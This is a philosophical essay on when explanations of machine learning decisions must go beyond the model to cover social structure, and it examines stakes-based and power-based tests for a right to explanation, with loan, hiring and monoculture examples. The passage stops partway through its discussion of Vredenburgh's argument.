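# Normatively salient domains for machine learning explanation: deciding when explanations must go beyond the model

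## Explanations of a model and explanations beyond it

In machine learning, a program uses a large set of past examples to work out a rule for turning inputs into an output. The rule is the model, and the quantity it predicts is its target. Banks use such models to estimate whether borrowers will repay, hospitals to estimate which patients will need more care, and employers to rank candidates. Many models are opaque because they combine so many inputs in so many ways that even experts cannot say in ordinary terms why a model produced a particular output. The research field of explainable AI, also known as interpretable machine learning, develops methods for explaining these outputs.

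Most of these methods produce a model-level explanation, which accounts for an output using only the model's inputs, learned weights or internal workings. In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argued that in certain "normatively-salient domains", making sense of an output could also require an account of the social conditions that shaped the model's data, target or use. They call this a "socio-structural" explanation, shortened here to structural explanation. A domain is normatively salient, roughly, when moral considerations bear on what counts as an adequate explanation in it. Smart and Kasirzadeh develop hiring and medicine as examples, but recognising other such domains is harder.

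### Four ways to explain a loan refusal

An explanation consists of the thing to be explained (the explanandum) and what explains it (the explanans). In machine learning, the explanandum is usually a single prediction or decision. The explanans is a chart, a sentence or a list of numbers that a method derives from the model.

Suppose a bank's model scores each loan applicant's chance of repayment from 0 to 1, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 0.60 or more. One applicant, with an income of $40,000, a short credit history and sizeable debts, scores 0.52, so the bank refuses the loan. The applicant is the decision-subject, the person the decision is about.

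*Feature attribution* divides the score among the inputs. SHAP, a widely used method that borrows its rule from game theory, starts at the model's average score and adds one number per input until it arrives at the applicant's:

score = average score + contribution of input 1 + … + contribution of input *n*

SHAP calculates an input's contribution by adding the inputs one at a time, measuring how much the score changes when that input is added, and averaging the change over every possible order. If the average score is 0.70, the contributions might be +0.03 for steady employment, −0.06 for income, −0.05 for the short credit history and −0.10 for debts, which bring this applicant's score to 0.52. LIME, a related method, fits a small linear model to the large model's behaviour near this applicant and uses the linear model's weights as the contributions.

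*Counterfactual explanations* describe a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. In Smart and Kasirzadeh's loan example, the applicant would have received the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. This gives the applicant a goal, unlike a list of each input's contribution to the decision.

*Global summaries* describe the model's average behaviour over many applicants. To draw a partial dependence plot for income, an analyst sets everyone's income to one value, leaves their other details unchanged, averages the resulting scores, and repeats this for other incomes. The curve might rise steeply up to $60,000 and then flatten. The curve helps a developer check the model, but it doesn't explain why this applicant failed.

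*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of the internals of a neural network, a model made of simple connected units. Researchers examine the weights and the activity of the units, or remove a component and see what changes. In the bank's model, they might find a group of units that responds to missed payments and lowers scores. The work is slow, partly because one unit can respond to several unrelated things. Smart and Kasirzadeh cite a unit in a language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

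All these methods have known weaknesses. Small changes to the input or the model can alter the explanation substantially, and different methods can explain the same decision differently. There is also no guarantee that an explanation made after the fact matches what the model computed. The counterfactual may point the refused applicant towards a higher income when the real cause was an interaction between credit history and debt-to-income ratio. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends the field on this point, arguing that it is broadly right to give up some completeness, and even some realism, for an account people can follow.

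The case for structural explanation does not depend on these faults, though Smart and Kasirzadeh present it partly as a response to them. Even an exact attribution would start from the inputs the bank recorded and the target it chose. Morreale, Serrà and Mistufuji (2026) note in *Emergent, not Immanent* that much of the field assumes that whatever needs explaining exists within the model, where a good enough tool can find it. Whether that assumption is true depends on what the person asking wants to know.

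### Why the right answer depends on the contrast

A developer and a regulator can disagree about whether the same attribution plot explains anything. *Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, traces the disagreement to the why-question each brings. The usual measures of a good explanation, such as faithfulness to the model, describe how the plot relates to the model but reveal little about how well it answers those questions.

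The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981), and Haslanger (2015) works through it closely in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* A teacher announces that a class of fifty will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final exam and gets the A. The correct explanation is that she wrote the best final in the class. Saying that her final was original and thoughtful would be enough in an ordinary class, but not in this one, because ten students might have written such finals and nine of them would not have received an A.

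The question "Why did Mary get an A?" is ambiguous until someone supplies a contrast. It might mean why Mary got an A rather than a B or a C, or why Mary got it rather than Bob or Susan. It might even mean why Mary rather than Barack Obama, in which case it is enough to reply that Mary was enrolled and took the exam. An explanation has to give a relevant difference between what happened and the alternatives the questioner has in mind.

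The grading rule limits which outcomes were possible. If each of the fifty students could independently receive any of three grades, the class would have 3⁵⁰ possible outcomes, about 7 × 10²³. The teacher's rule allows only 50!/(1! × 24! × 25!) of these, about 3 × 10¹⁵, or roughly one in 200 million. An explanation that treats Mary's grade as independent of Bob's compares the actual grades with outcomes that the rule made impossible.

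The same holds for the loan. If the applicant asks why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it, an attribution or a counterfactual answers the question directly. But a city council might ask why the bank refuses people from one district twice as often as people from the next. No attribution for a single applicant answers that, and a global summary can at most identify the inputs on which the districts differ. Suppose instead that the bank has money for only a hundred loans a month. The refused applicant is then in Bob's position. Another $5,000 of income would have helped only by displacing another applicant, and if every applicant earned $5,000 more, the bank would still make only a hundred loans.

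Garfinkel's classroom example shows that when a structure ties outcomes together, a correct explanation may have to mention that structure. Any moral reason to mention it has to come from elsewhere, because nothing in the classroom is unjust. The teacher announced the rule, and Mary earned the grade under it.

### Social structure

Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, focuses on what some explanations conceal. She asks why women continue to be economically disadvantaged relative to men, rather than reaching parity, and gives three candidate answers. The biological explanation is that women by nature have less of what high-paying jobs require. The individualistic explanation is that women, more than men, prefer time with their children to a well-paid career and choose accordingly. The structural explanation is that women occupy a position in a self-sustaining economic system that disadvantages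 them.

Haslanger illustrates the structural answer with a story taken from the philosophers Susan Moller Okin and Ann Cudd. Larry and Lisa are equally talented, educated and experienced, and neither has any prejudice about who should do what at home. They have a baby. They can't afford decent childcare, and women where they live earn on average 75% of what men earn, so it is reasonable for Lisa to be the one who cuts back on work. Larry gains experience and, with it, more power in the relationship. Employers who see many couples do this begin to doubt that women will stay in demanding jobs, so they pay women less and promote them less often. This maintains the wage gap that made the couple's choice reasonable.

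Lisa quit because she wanted what was best for the family, but this does not explain well why she quit and Larry did not. Haslanger uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between a triggering cause, which sets an event off, and a structuring cause, which explains why the trigger leads to this result rather than another. Lisa's decision was the triggering cause. The wage gap and the price of childcare were structuring causes that shaped what she could decide. Both explanations can be correct, since they answer different questions.

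Haslanger claims that the structural explanation has two advantages. It is more stable, because it also covers another mother, Mona, who has the same options as Lisa but whose upbringing and psychology are nothing like hers. It also reveals an injustice. If women earn less simply because they prefer caring for children, others should respect that preference and there is little to correct.

Smart and Kasirzadeh take their definition of a social structure from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2006) defines a structure as "the confluence of institutional rules and interactive routines", together with the mobilisation of resources and physical things such as buildings and roads. Individuals act against this background, which is historically given and fairly stable over time. Structures enable action as well as constrain it, because they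 offer people options. McKeown, in *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, stresses that Young's idea is broad. It includes habits, attitudes and norms as well as institutions, and people reproduce structures by following their routines without thinking about the structures themselves.

Under such a wide definition, every machine learning model has social structure behind it. In a shorter version of the same essay, Young (2005) wrote that all social structures constrain people, and that injustice depends on how they do so and with what consequences. Structural injustice exists when institutions together put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others power or abundance, whether or not anyone intends it.

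Philosophers have raised difficulties for explanations of this kind. *Social structural explanation*, a survey of the debate, notes that a word like "capitalism" covers a network of mechanisms, and that if a structure is supposed to work by shaping people's attitudes, the explanation should cite something that could plausibly shape them. Structures are also hard to separate from individuals, since norms and ideologies exist partly in people's heads. Lauren Ross, a philosopher of science, proposes a causal account in which social structures explain outcomes by acting as constraints.

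The demand for a mechanism suits machine learning well, because social conditions can affect a model at only a few points. Someone offering a structural explanation can say whether the condition shaped the training data, the choice of target or the way people use the output. "For twenty years this firm promoted mostly men, and the model learned from those promotions" meets that standard, but "sexism in the industry" does not.

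### The hiring example

Smart and Kasirzadeh's 2024 proposal extends to explanation a line of thought that Kasirzadeh had already applied to fairness metrics, the formulas researchers use to check whether a model treats groups alike. According to *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), Kasirzadeh drew on Young to argue that these formulas condense fairness into a single number and leave out power and social dynamics. Smart and Kasirzadeh's main case study is a racially biased algorithm for allocating health care, but they first illustrate structural explanation with a simpler example, an invented company.

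The company uses a model to recommend candidates for senior executive posts, and the model consistently ranks men above women. A SHAP attribution compares a man, X, with a woman, Y. X's ten years of leadership experience in technology add 0.4 to his score, and Y's seven years add 0.2 to hers. Attributions for other women look similar. From these attributions alone, one would conclude that the women rank lower because they have less experience.

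Auditors then look further and find that the company trained the model on its own hiring records from 2000 to 2020, in which 85% of the executives were men. The model also subtracts 0.1 per year for any career gap longer than six months. Among the candidates, 40% of the women have gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10% of the men, averaging one year. The gaps often fall at the ages when people have children. Finally, the model does not account for where candidates live, although family duties often tie women to jobs close to home.

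A woman with an average career gap loses 0.25 points, which is more than the entire difference between X and Y in the attribution. Although the same rule applies to everyone, the penalty averaged across all candidates is about 0.10 points per woman and 0.01 per man, or ten times as much for women.

Less of this lies beyond the model than the example suggests. A more thorough attribution would have listed the career-gap penalty, and a global summary broken down by sex would have shown whom it affects. But no analysis of the model could show that women have more and longer gaps because of who does the childcare, and without that reason a company might well take the gaps as a sign of weaker commitment. Similarly, a model's weights may reflect that past executives in the hiring records were mostly men, but they contain nothing about why. The geographical finding concerns an input the model never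 received, so an attribution cannot assign that input a contribution. This finding is also the least developed of the three, because Smart and Kasirzadeh give no figure for it and do not trace how the omission lowers any woman's score.

Four remedies follow in their account:

- cap the contribution of continuous experience at +0.2
- add a new input, "diverse experience", that gives credit for varied careers, including those with gaps
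- add to the training data 500 profiles of successful executives who took one to three years out, at least half of them women
- require a person to review any candidate whom the system ranks lower mainly because of career gaps, where the difference is more than 0.2

An average gap for a woman would be enough to trigger the review. With only the first attribution, the company would have had no reason to try any of these remedies and would have looked for women with longer experience instead. Three of the remedies change the model or its data, the fourth changes how staff handle its output, and none changes childcare. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) uses "structural intervention" for a more ambitious change, in which predictions affect people's later lives differently, so that a bad score does less harm. The hiring remedies show that a structural explanation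 can be useful to people who have no power over the structure itself.

Smart and Kasirzadeh made up the company and its numbers, and they call the case a toy example. It can illustrate what a structural explanation would contain, but it is not evidence of how often such an explanation would change a decision.

### A proposal without a test

Smart and Kasirzadeh mainly use contrasting examples to show when a use of machine learning calls for an explanation that goes beyond the model. They write that a map of the most influential pixels may suffice for a model that tells cats from dogs in pictures. But this kind of explanation does not suffice, in their view, for a health algorithm that underestimates the risk to some racial groups because it treats low past spending as a sign of good health.

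Few readers will dispute either verdict, but the two cases differ in almost every respect. One concerns animals and the other people, and a mistake about a dog is harmless while a mistake about a patient can kill. The health algorithm also worked to one group's disadvantage, and its input was a poor proxy for the quantity that mattered. Patients also have little say in how a hospital ranks its cases. Any of these differences might make structural explanation necessary, and we cannot tell which from these two cases alone.

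The paper's terms do not make clear which domains count as normatively salient. "Normatively-salient domains" appears in the abstract but not in the body. Elsewhere Smart and Kasirzadeh write of domains "with substantial societal impact", "high-stake decision domains" and "socially salient applications". They treat these phrases as interchangeable, but the phrases pick out different domains. A model that predicts cracks in aircraft engines has very high stakes, because people stand to lose a great deal if it errs, but metal fatigue has no social history. A model that chooses which video to play next may have a large effect on society even though little depends on any one choice. The strength of the claim also varies. In the abstract, interpretation "could require" a structural explanation, while in the conclusion a deep structural understanding "is required" in high-stakes domains. The journal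 record of the paper, Kasirzadeh's *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024), has a different abstract, in which the claim holds only "in some cases".

They also concede that structural explanations are "not always useful or applicable in every situation", and say that how well such explanations work depends on the complexity of the social system, the quality of the data and the goals of the analysis. These factors are worth checking before commissioning a study because they affect whether a structural explanation would succeed, but they give little help in deciding whether one is necessary.

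Smart and Kasirzadeh might resist the request for a criterion. They favour a pluralist view on which the adequacy of an explanation depends on the specific inquiry, and a fixed list of domains would fit that view badly. This is a fair philosophical reply, but it is less help to a legislator or a bank's compliance department, who must decide what to record and disclose before anyone has asked a question, and who can err by requiring too much as well as too little.

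### Whether anyone owes an explanation, and how far it must reach

Part of the trouble is that "normatively salient" covers two questions. One is whether anyone has a moral or legal duty to give the decision-subject, or the public, an explanation at all. The other is whether a good explanation must go beyond the model.

A bank can owe a loan applicant an explanation that need not go beyond the model. Suppose the bank refused the loan because a clerk typed the applicant's income as $4,000 instead of $40,000. The bank surely owes the applicant a reason, and an attribution provides one. It would show that income made a suspiciously large negative contribution, which would lead the applicant to spot the missing zero and the bank to correct the record. A history of credit in the applicant's neighbourhood would add nothing to this answer and might obscure it.

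The reverse can also happen. Suppose a music service almost never recommends recordings from the 1920s, and a listener wonders why. The model-level explanation is that old recordings have few plays and so score low. A fuller explanation, structural in Young's sense, is that record companies reissued little from that decade, copyright rules made reissues difficult, and the model learned from what people could hear. A listener who wants to know why the 1920s are missing when the 1960s are not needs the fuller explanation. That does not mean the service owes the listener any explanation.

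*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that technical opacity, whatever its benefits, may let decision-makers avoid accountability. That is a reason to require a bank to explain its refusals, whether they stem from a typing error or from a century of segregation. Taylor (2023), however, argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the moral motives behind a right to explanation call for something difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. If Taylor is right, people may have a good claim to an explanation that no method can draw from the model.

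*Trust in Transparency* (2025) reports a user study in which participants valued explanations that covered societal, economic and individual factors as well as technical detail. The study was very small, a limitation noted in the paper. Even a larger study would measure only demand, which doesn't establish whether people have a claim to an explanation, because they can want one without having a claim to it, or have a claim and never think of asking.

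Keeping the two matters apart also gives some reason to doubt that "domain" is the right word. The applicant with the mistyped income and the city council asking about its districts are dealing with the same bank, model and area of use. The bank may owe both an answer. The applicant's answer can stop at the model, but the council's has to cover who was able to build up a credit history in each district, and why.

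## Stakes as a test: how much hangs on the decision

The most familiar test for whether people are owed an explanation of a decision is how much the decision matters. On the common view, they have a claim to one only when the stakes are high. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) counts loans, hiring, healthcare and legal outcomes as high-stakes, and film and product recommendations as low-stakes. Stakes can also be treated as a matter of degree. Under a proposal in *Beyond Explanation* (2026), people who lose a job, a loan or an online account through an algorithmic decision would get access to evidence about it, and the amount would depend on what was at stake.

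The view is attractive partly because explanations take time and effort, so it makes sense to require them where people have most to lose. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from medicine. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to another doctor might make fewer mistakes but would also see fewer patients. Newly qualified doctors therefore have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors, who make fewer errors and whose time is worth more, do not.

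### What stakes measure

Stakes are how much the decision-subject, or others, stand to gain or lose by a decision. One simple way to put a number on them is

expected loss = probability of a wrong decision × harm if it is wrong

This formula treats some very different cases alike. A one-in-a-million chance of wrongly losing a $300,000 house and a one-in-ten chance of wrongly losing $3 both have an expected loss of 30 cents, but few people would say they create equal claims to an explanation. The result also depends on when the loss is calculated, since the 30 cents a bank counts when designing its system becomes $300,000 once a family has lost its house.

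The stakes also depend on whether a mistake can be undone. When a bank's software flags a card payment as fraudulent, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the purchase. A false alarm is annoying, but the customer can fix it in a minute. A wrongly jailed defendant may win release but can't get the lost weeks back.

It also matters who bears the loss. Doshi-Velez and colleagues count only effects on people other than the decision-maker. Investors who lose their own money owe nobody an explanation of their strategy, but those who lose a client's money may well owe the client one. In many decisions, several people have something to lose and their interests conflict. Approving a bad loan harms the lender and perhaps the borrower, while refusing a good one harms mainly the applicant.

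### Decisions, not domains

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that whether an explanation is needed depends on the act and the harm it may do. Microsoft, Google, the World Economic Forum and many ethicists have instead called for AI itself to be explicable. A parent can reasonably demand to know why Robbins's daughter hit her brother, because she hurt someone, but nobody minds if she can't say why she suddenly started dancing. It would be odd to conclude from the first incident that children in general must be explicable. Likewise, a loan refusal calls for an explanation whether a model or a human loan officer makes it.

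Robbins concludes that nobody should leave a decision that needs an explanation to an opaque model, and even argues that explicability would make machine learning redundant. Robbins is mainly concerned with explanations for the model's user, such as a physician reading a scan, who must be able to overrule a bad result. A refused applicant may learn that their debt-to-income ratio counted against them without being able to judge whether it should have. Robbins accepts that people affected by a decision sometimes need explanations too, but for other reasons, such as contesting a mistake.

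If Robbins is right, "high-stakes domain" is at best a loose shorthand, because one domain can contain very different kinds of decisions. Few areas have higher stakes than emergency medicine. Robbins describes software that monitors emergency calls and alerts the operator when it detects voice patterns of cardiac arrest. On average, it is 30 seconds faster than operators, and its accuracy is 93% compared with their 73%. Robbins thinks the software cannot cause harm, since at worst it stays silent and leaves the operator no worse off, and that we should therefore judge it on its accuracy and not on its reasons.

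That holds only while operators keep using their own judgement. Robbins mentions the worry that they may come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong. If the two percentages are the shares of cardiac arrests recognised, operators who relied entirely on the software would miss 7 cases in 100 instead of 27. That would save lives overall, but some patients might die because the software missed an arrest that an unaided operator would have recognised. Robbins concedes that it would be very hard to show that an algorithm carries no risk of harm.

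A video site's choice of what to play next is trivial, but the same site also makes serious decisions, such as whether to close the account of someone who makes a living from videos.

In practice, a requirement to explain has to apply to a kind of decision, such as refusing a mortgage or flagging a payment. These categories are narrower than "lending" and broader than one person's refusal. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that we generally expect people to be able to give their reasons afterwards if asked, but a computer system keeps no record of how it reached a decision unless its designers build it to. The designers have to choose what to store before any particular applicant appears, so the requirement cannot be set applicant by applicant.

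### Two early tests

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe two cases in which a system needs no explanation. The first is when bad results have no significant consequences. The second is when people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it despite its imperfections. One of their examples is aircraft collision avoidance, where an error could kill hundreds of people, so on their view high stakes alone do not make an explanation necessary.

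Explanation is necessary when the developers have formalised the problem incompletely, so that something that matters is missing from the system's objective or from the tests it has to pass. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this from uncertainty. Engineers who are unsure where a missile is can put a number on their uncertainty and reason with it, but they can't do that for a consideration they have left out.

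Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations of this kind:

- scientists want new knowledge and can't specify in advance what it will look like
- a task is too complex for anyone to test every way it could go wrong
- an ethical aim, such as fairness, is too abstract to encode fully
- the objective only approximates the real goal, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment
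- two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, conflict in ways nobody fully understands

By this test, an ordinary spam filter needs no explanation. Most mistakes only require the recipient to spend a moment in the junk folder. The problem is also well defined and well studied, since recipients can say whether a message was junk and developers have worked on it for decades.

The test gives a different result for a bail decision. A judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and a model may estimate the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. A mistake can keep an innocent person in jail or free someone who goes on to hurt others. The model's target also omits much of what the judge must consider. No formula settles how much risk to the public justifies taking away someone's liberty, and fair treatment is even harder to encode.

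Doshi-Velez and colleagues, whose group included lawyers, start from how society treats human decision-makers. They find three conditions under which people generally think that a decision-maker has to explain:

- the decision has affected someone else
- there is value in knowing whether it was a mistake, because someone could compensate for it or decide better in future
- there is some reason to suspect a mistake, such as unreliable inputs, an outcome that makes no sense, or doubts about the integrity of the process

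Each condition is a matter of degree, and none is decisive. People may demand an explanation on thin evidence of wrongdoing if the injury is serious and a court could easily redress it. Strong evidence can justify the same demand even when the harm is fairly minor.

The spam filter meets these conditions only weakly. It affects both sender and recipient, but little depends on one message, the recipient can retrieve it without knowing why it was filtered, and an occasional error doesn't indicate a deeper fault. The case for an explanation is stronger when a small business's invoices all end up in its customers' junk folders. The business is losing money and could fix the problem if it knew the cause, and the consistent failure suggests that something is wrong. The filter's provider may owe this business an explanation, even though it doesn't owe one to most senders.

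In the bail case, the defendant has lost their liberty, and a court that discovers a mistake can restore it. The requirement for some reason to suspect a mistake is harder to meet. A defendant who knows only that the judge refused bail may have no evidence of error without an explanation. Robbins notes the same problem with loans, where a wrongly refused applicant may never learn that they have grounds for complaint.

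Doshi-Velez and colleagues offer a partial answer. They allow suspicion to come from the setting alone, when someone makes highly consequential decisions and could gain by making them badly. Some of their examples from American law go further. A judge can usually rule on a request for a hearing with little or no explanation, but must give reasons for a criminal sentence even if the defendant has not identified an error, so that the defendant can detect and challenge any.

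Other examples from the same survey suggest that high stakes don't always require an explanation, because other considerations can outweigh the claim to one. Nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness, however much depends on the verdict. One justification is that jurors who had to explain themselves might prefer popular results to correct ones. Divorce can also change a person's life, but couples can divorce without giving the court a reason, because Americans came to regard those reasons as private.

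### Small decisions in a large pattern

The junk-mail example points to a more general difficulty. Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024), in *Algorithmic decision-making*, examine what they call the Simple Stakes Thesis, a plain version of the common view that the stakes of a decision settle whether it creates a right to an explanation. They argue that this is too simple, because a one-off decision with low stakes may belong to a pattern of decisions whose stakes are high, and even the low-stakes decision may then give someone a right to an explanation. This makes the right more demanding than people had recognised, and a test based on stakes much harder to apply.

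Small losses can add up for one person or across many people. Suppose an online shop's model denies a customer a $2 discount. If it does so every week for ten years, that customer loses $1,040. If it does so once to each of a million customers, no one loses more than $2, but together they lose $2 million. The customer who loses $1,040 has a personal stake in knowing why. It is less clear that each of the million customers has an individual claim to an explanation, rather than a collective claim to an account of the shop's policy.

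The test must also specify which patterns of decisions count. Every decision belongs to some large group, so if any group counts, the stakes are always high and the test excludes nothing. One plausible limit is to group decisions only when they share a cause, because explaining one then helps to explain the others. Decisions by several firms that use the same model are a clear example.

### Ten firms and one model

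Suppose a qualified candidate applies to ten firms, each of which wrongly rejects such candidates with probability 0.3. If the firms make their errors independently,

P(all ten reject) = 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000059

or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same model with the same cut-off and the same information about the candidate, they either all make the mistake or all avoid it, so

P(all ten reject) = 0.3

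or 3 in 10, which is about 50,000 times as high. Either way, the candidate can expect three wrongful rejections on average, and an auditor who inspected any one firm would find the same 30% error rate. The difference lies in how the errors fall. Among 100,000 qualified candidates, independent errors would on average exclude fewer than one from all ten firms, while the shared model would exclude 30,000. Even a little sharing matters. If the firms divided their business among three vendors whose models erred independently, the probability would be 0.3³, or 2.7%.

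When all ten firms share a model, a candidate wrongly rejected by the first is also rejected by the other nine. If the firms' errors were independent, the chance of all nine rejecting that candidate would be about 2 in 100,000.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) consider whether arbitrary decisions wrong the people they affect. They call a decision arbitrary when it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. An employer whose software rejects good candidates because of a quirk harms its own business, but Creel and Hellman deny that this alone wrongs the candidates. A candidate who complained of arbitrariness would have to claim that the employer owed them a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently, and it is hard to see where such a duty would come from. Creel and Hellman make exceptions for criminal justice and for employers that have promised to use certain criteria.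 An employer that rejects people because of their race does wrong them, but for a reason other than arbitrariness.

When many employers use the same flawed tool, a candidate it rejects has no other employer to turn to. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale requires a justification, which an arbitrary tool lacks. Even a tool that serves employers well may not have a sufficient justification. The seriousness of the exclusion depends on the number and importance of the opportunities the person loses. These measure the stakes of the whole pattern of rejections, not of any single one.

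This can happen even when firms buy different products, because models trained on the same data can pick up the same accidental patterns. Creel and Hellman cite a finding that clinical deep-learning systems drew their patient data disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York.

Their main remedy is randomisation rather than explanation. Suppose that ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and that one model wrongly rejects only Juan while another wrongly rejects only Alice. The models are equally good, so firms could pick one at random for each decision without finding out why either made its mistake. Juan and Alice would then each have a chance of being accepted somewhere.

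High stakes can therefore be a reason to change a system without explaining it. But explanations still have uses that randomisation can't replace. Creel and Hellman mention that they can expose forbidden factors such as race, show applicants what they could improve, and let them correct false records, such as a bankruptcy that never happened. If ten firms reject an applicant because of the same false record, correcting it once could reverse all ten rejections.

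### Evidence on shared models

The idea that sharing algorithms creates distinct risks predates Creel and Hellman's paper. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that decision-makers who converge on one algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed that sharing components such as training data makes outcomes more alike, and tests on fairness benchmarks supported this for training data. Later studies have looked at where hiring systems fall between the two extremes of the ten-firm example.

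Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used models from one vendor, pymetrics. The models scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. On average they recommended against 41.8% of applications, which in practice usually means rejection. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% failed at all of them, and of those who applied to ten, 4% did. If every decision were independent and had the average rejection rate, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others, but after adjusting for this, Bommasani and colleagues still find that significantly more people fail at every position than independence predicts.

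These figures include deserved rejections, so they are not estimates of wrongful exclusion. Some applicants may have suited few of the jobs, but in a simulation with 939 applicants and 495 models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. In a more realistic version of the simulation, people applied only to jobs connected to their actual choices by shared applicants. They would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

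Bommasani and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment by the economist Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. There, the rate of total rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. The contrast is weaker evidence against shared vendors than it appears, because Kline's team designed the applications to be equally appealing apart from the traits under study, so there were no weak candidates for every company to turn down.

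Using different models may not help much if they make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Agreement was higher among more accurate models. The paper also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas independent rankings would leave out 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%.

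Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, link much of the agreement to post-training, the further training meant to make a language model useful after it has learned from a large body of text. They asked ten models to choose between pairs of invented candidates. Before post-training, at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival for 5.6% of candidates. Afterwards the figure was 17.3%. Most of the rise probably reflects better agreement about who is qualified, which is what employers want. But merit can't explain why the rate after post-training was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones with the same qualifications.

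Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object to calculations like the one in the ten-firm example because they assume that each firm hires everyone who clears a fixed threshold, so that independent errors create extra jobs. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether or not the firms share a model. Rejection for one job also need not lead to rejection for the next, since the runner-up for the first may be the top remaining candidate for the second. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues found that the applicants who got jobs were happier with them under a single shared model, because they had more offers to choose from.

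This is a good reply to the claim that shared models put more people out of work. It is weaker in lending, where a bank may approve everyone above a set score. Much of the case for explanation also remains. Someone rejected by ten firms because of one false record has more to gain from learning why than someone rejected ten times through unrelated bad luck, even if the same number of people are out of work.

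A firm can measure its own error rate, but it can't tell from its records whether other firms reject the same people. Bone and colleagues conclude that individual firms would struggle even to identify this problem, and that regulators should measure how closely firms' biases match. Without that measurement, a firm may be unable to tell how much is at stake in its own decisions.

### How far the explanation must reach

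High stakes can show that someone owes an explanation, but they do not determine what it must contain. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe a legal standard that requires an explanation only of the model's behavior, even when the accusation is serious. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, an investigator changes only the applicant's race in the input and sees whether the decision changes. If race improperly affected the decision, the law requires no further explanation. The company may choose to investigate whether bad training data or a bad algorithm was responsible.

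A decision whose stakes fall below the threshold can still raise a question that leads beyond the model. Robbins argues that software for spotting cancerous moles needs no explanation because a positive result leads only to a biopsy. This overlooks the cancers the software misses, but even if Robbins is right, the software works poorly on dark skin. Robbins observes that this is a fault in the software's performance, not in the reasons it relies on. Finding the cause would still mean asking whose skin appeared in the training images, and why.

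The example of the ten firms also shows that the size of a loss does not determine whether an explanation must go beyond the model. Creel and Hellman imagine a model that marks down graduates of Williams College because the few in its training data happened to have poor ratings. If all ten firms used it, a graduate could lose ten jobs. An attribution would reveal the penalty, and there would be no social history to add because the pattern was an accident. Now suppose the shared model instead penalises career gaps, as in Smart and Kasirzadeh's hiring example, and a woman who took time out to raise children loses the same ten jobs. An attribution would reveal this penalty too, but it would not explain why the penalty falls mostly on women. Explaining that requires social history, even though she has lost no more than the Williams graduate.

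## Power and recourse as a test: who decides and what the person can do

In 2009, when only 8% of eighth graders in Washington, D.C., were at grade level in mathematics, the city introduced IMPACT, a model for identifying poor teachers. A research firm developed it, and the city used its scores to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find no one to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues were among those fired, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

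The teachers had a lot to lose, so the stakes alone might support their claim to an explanation. But they were also subject to an authority whose rules they could neither learn nor challenge. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases this right on the second fact. Her argument applies to opaque bureaucracies as much as to opaque models.

### Vredenburgh's argument

Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats rights as limits on decision-makers' discretion. Because such limits are a burden, a proposed right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose a burden that nobody affected could reasonably reject.

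Vredenburgh calls this interest informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to further them within an institution. It includes having a say in the rules, planning ahead to meet them, and getting mistakes or unfairness put right. Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this. He never learns what crime he is accused of, so he can't show that he is innocent, and he couldn't have avoided the charge by behaving differently.

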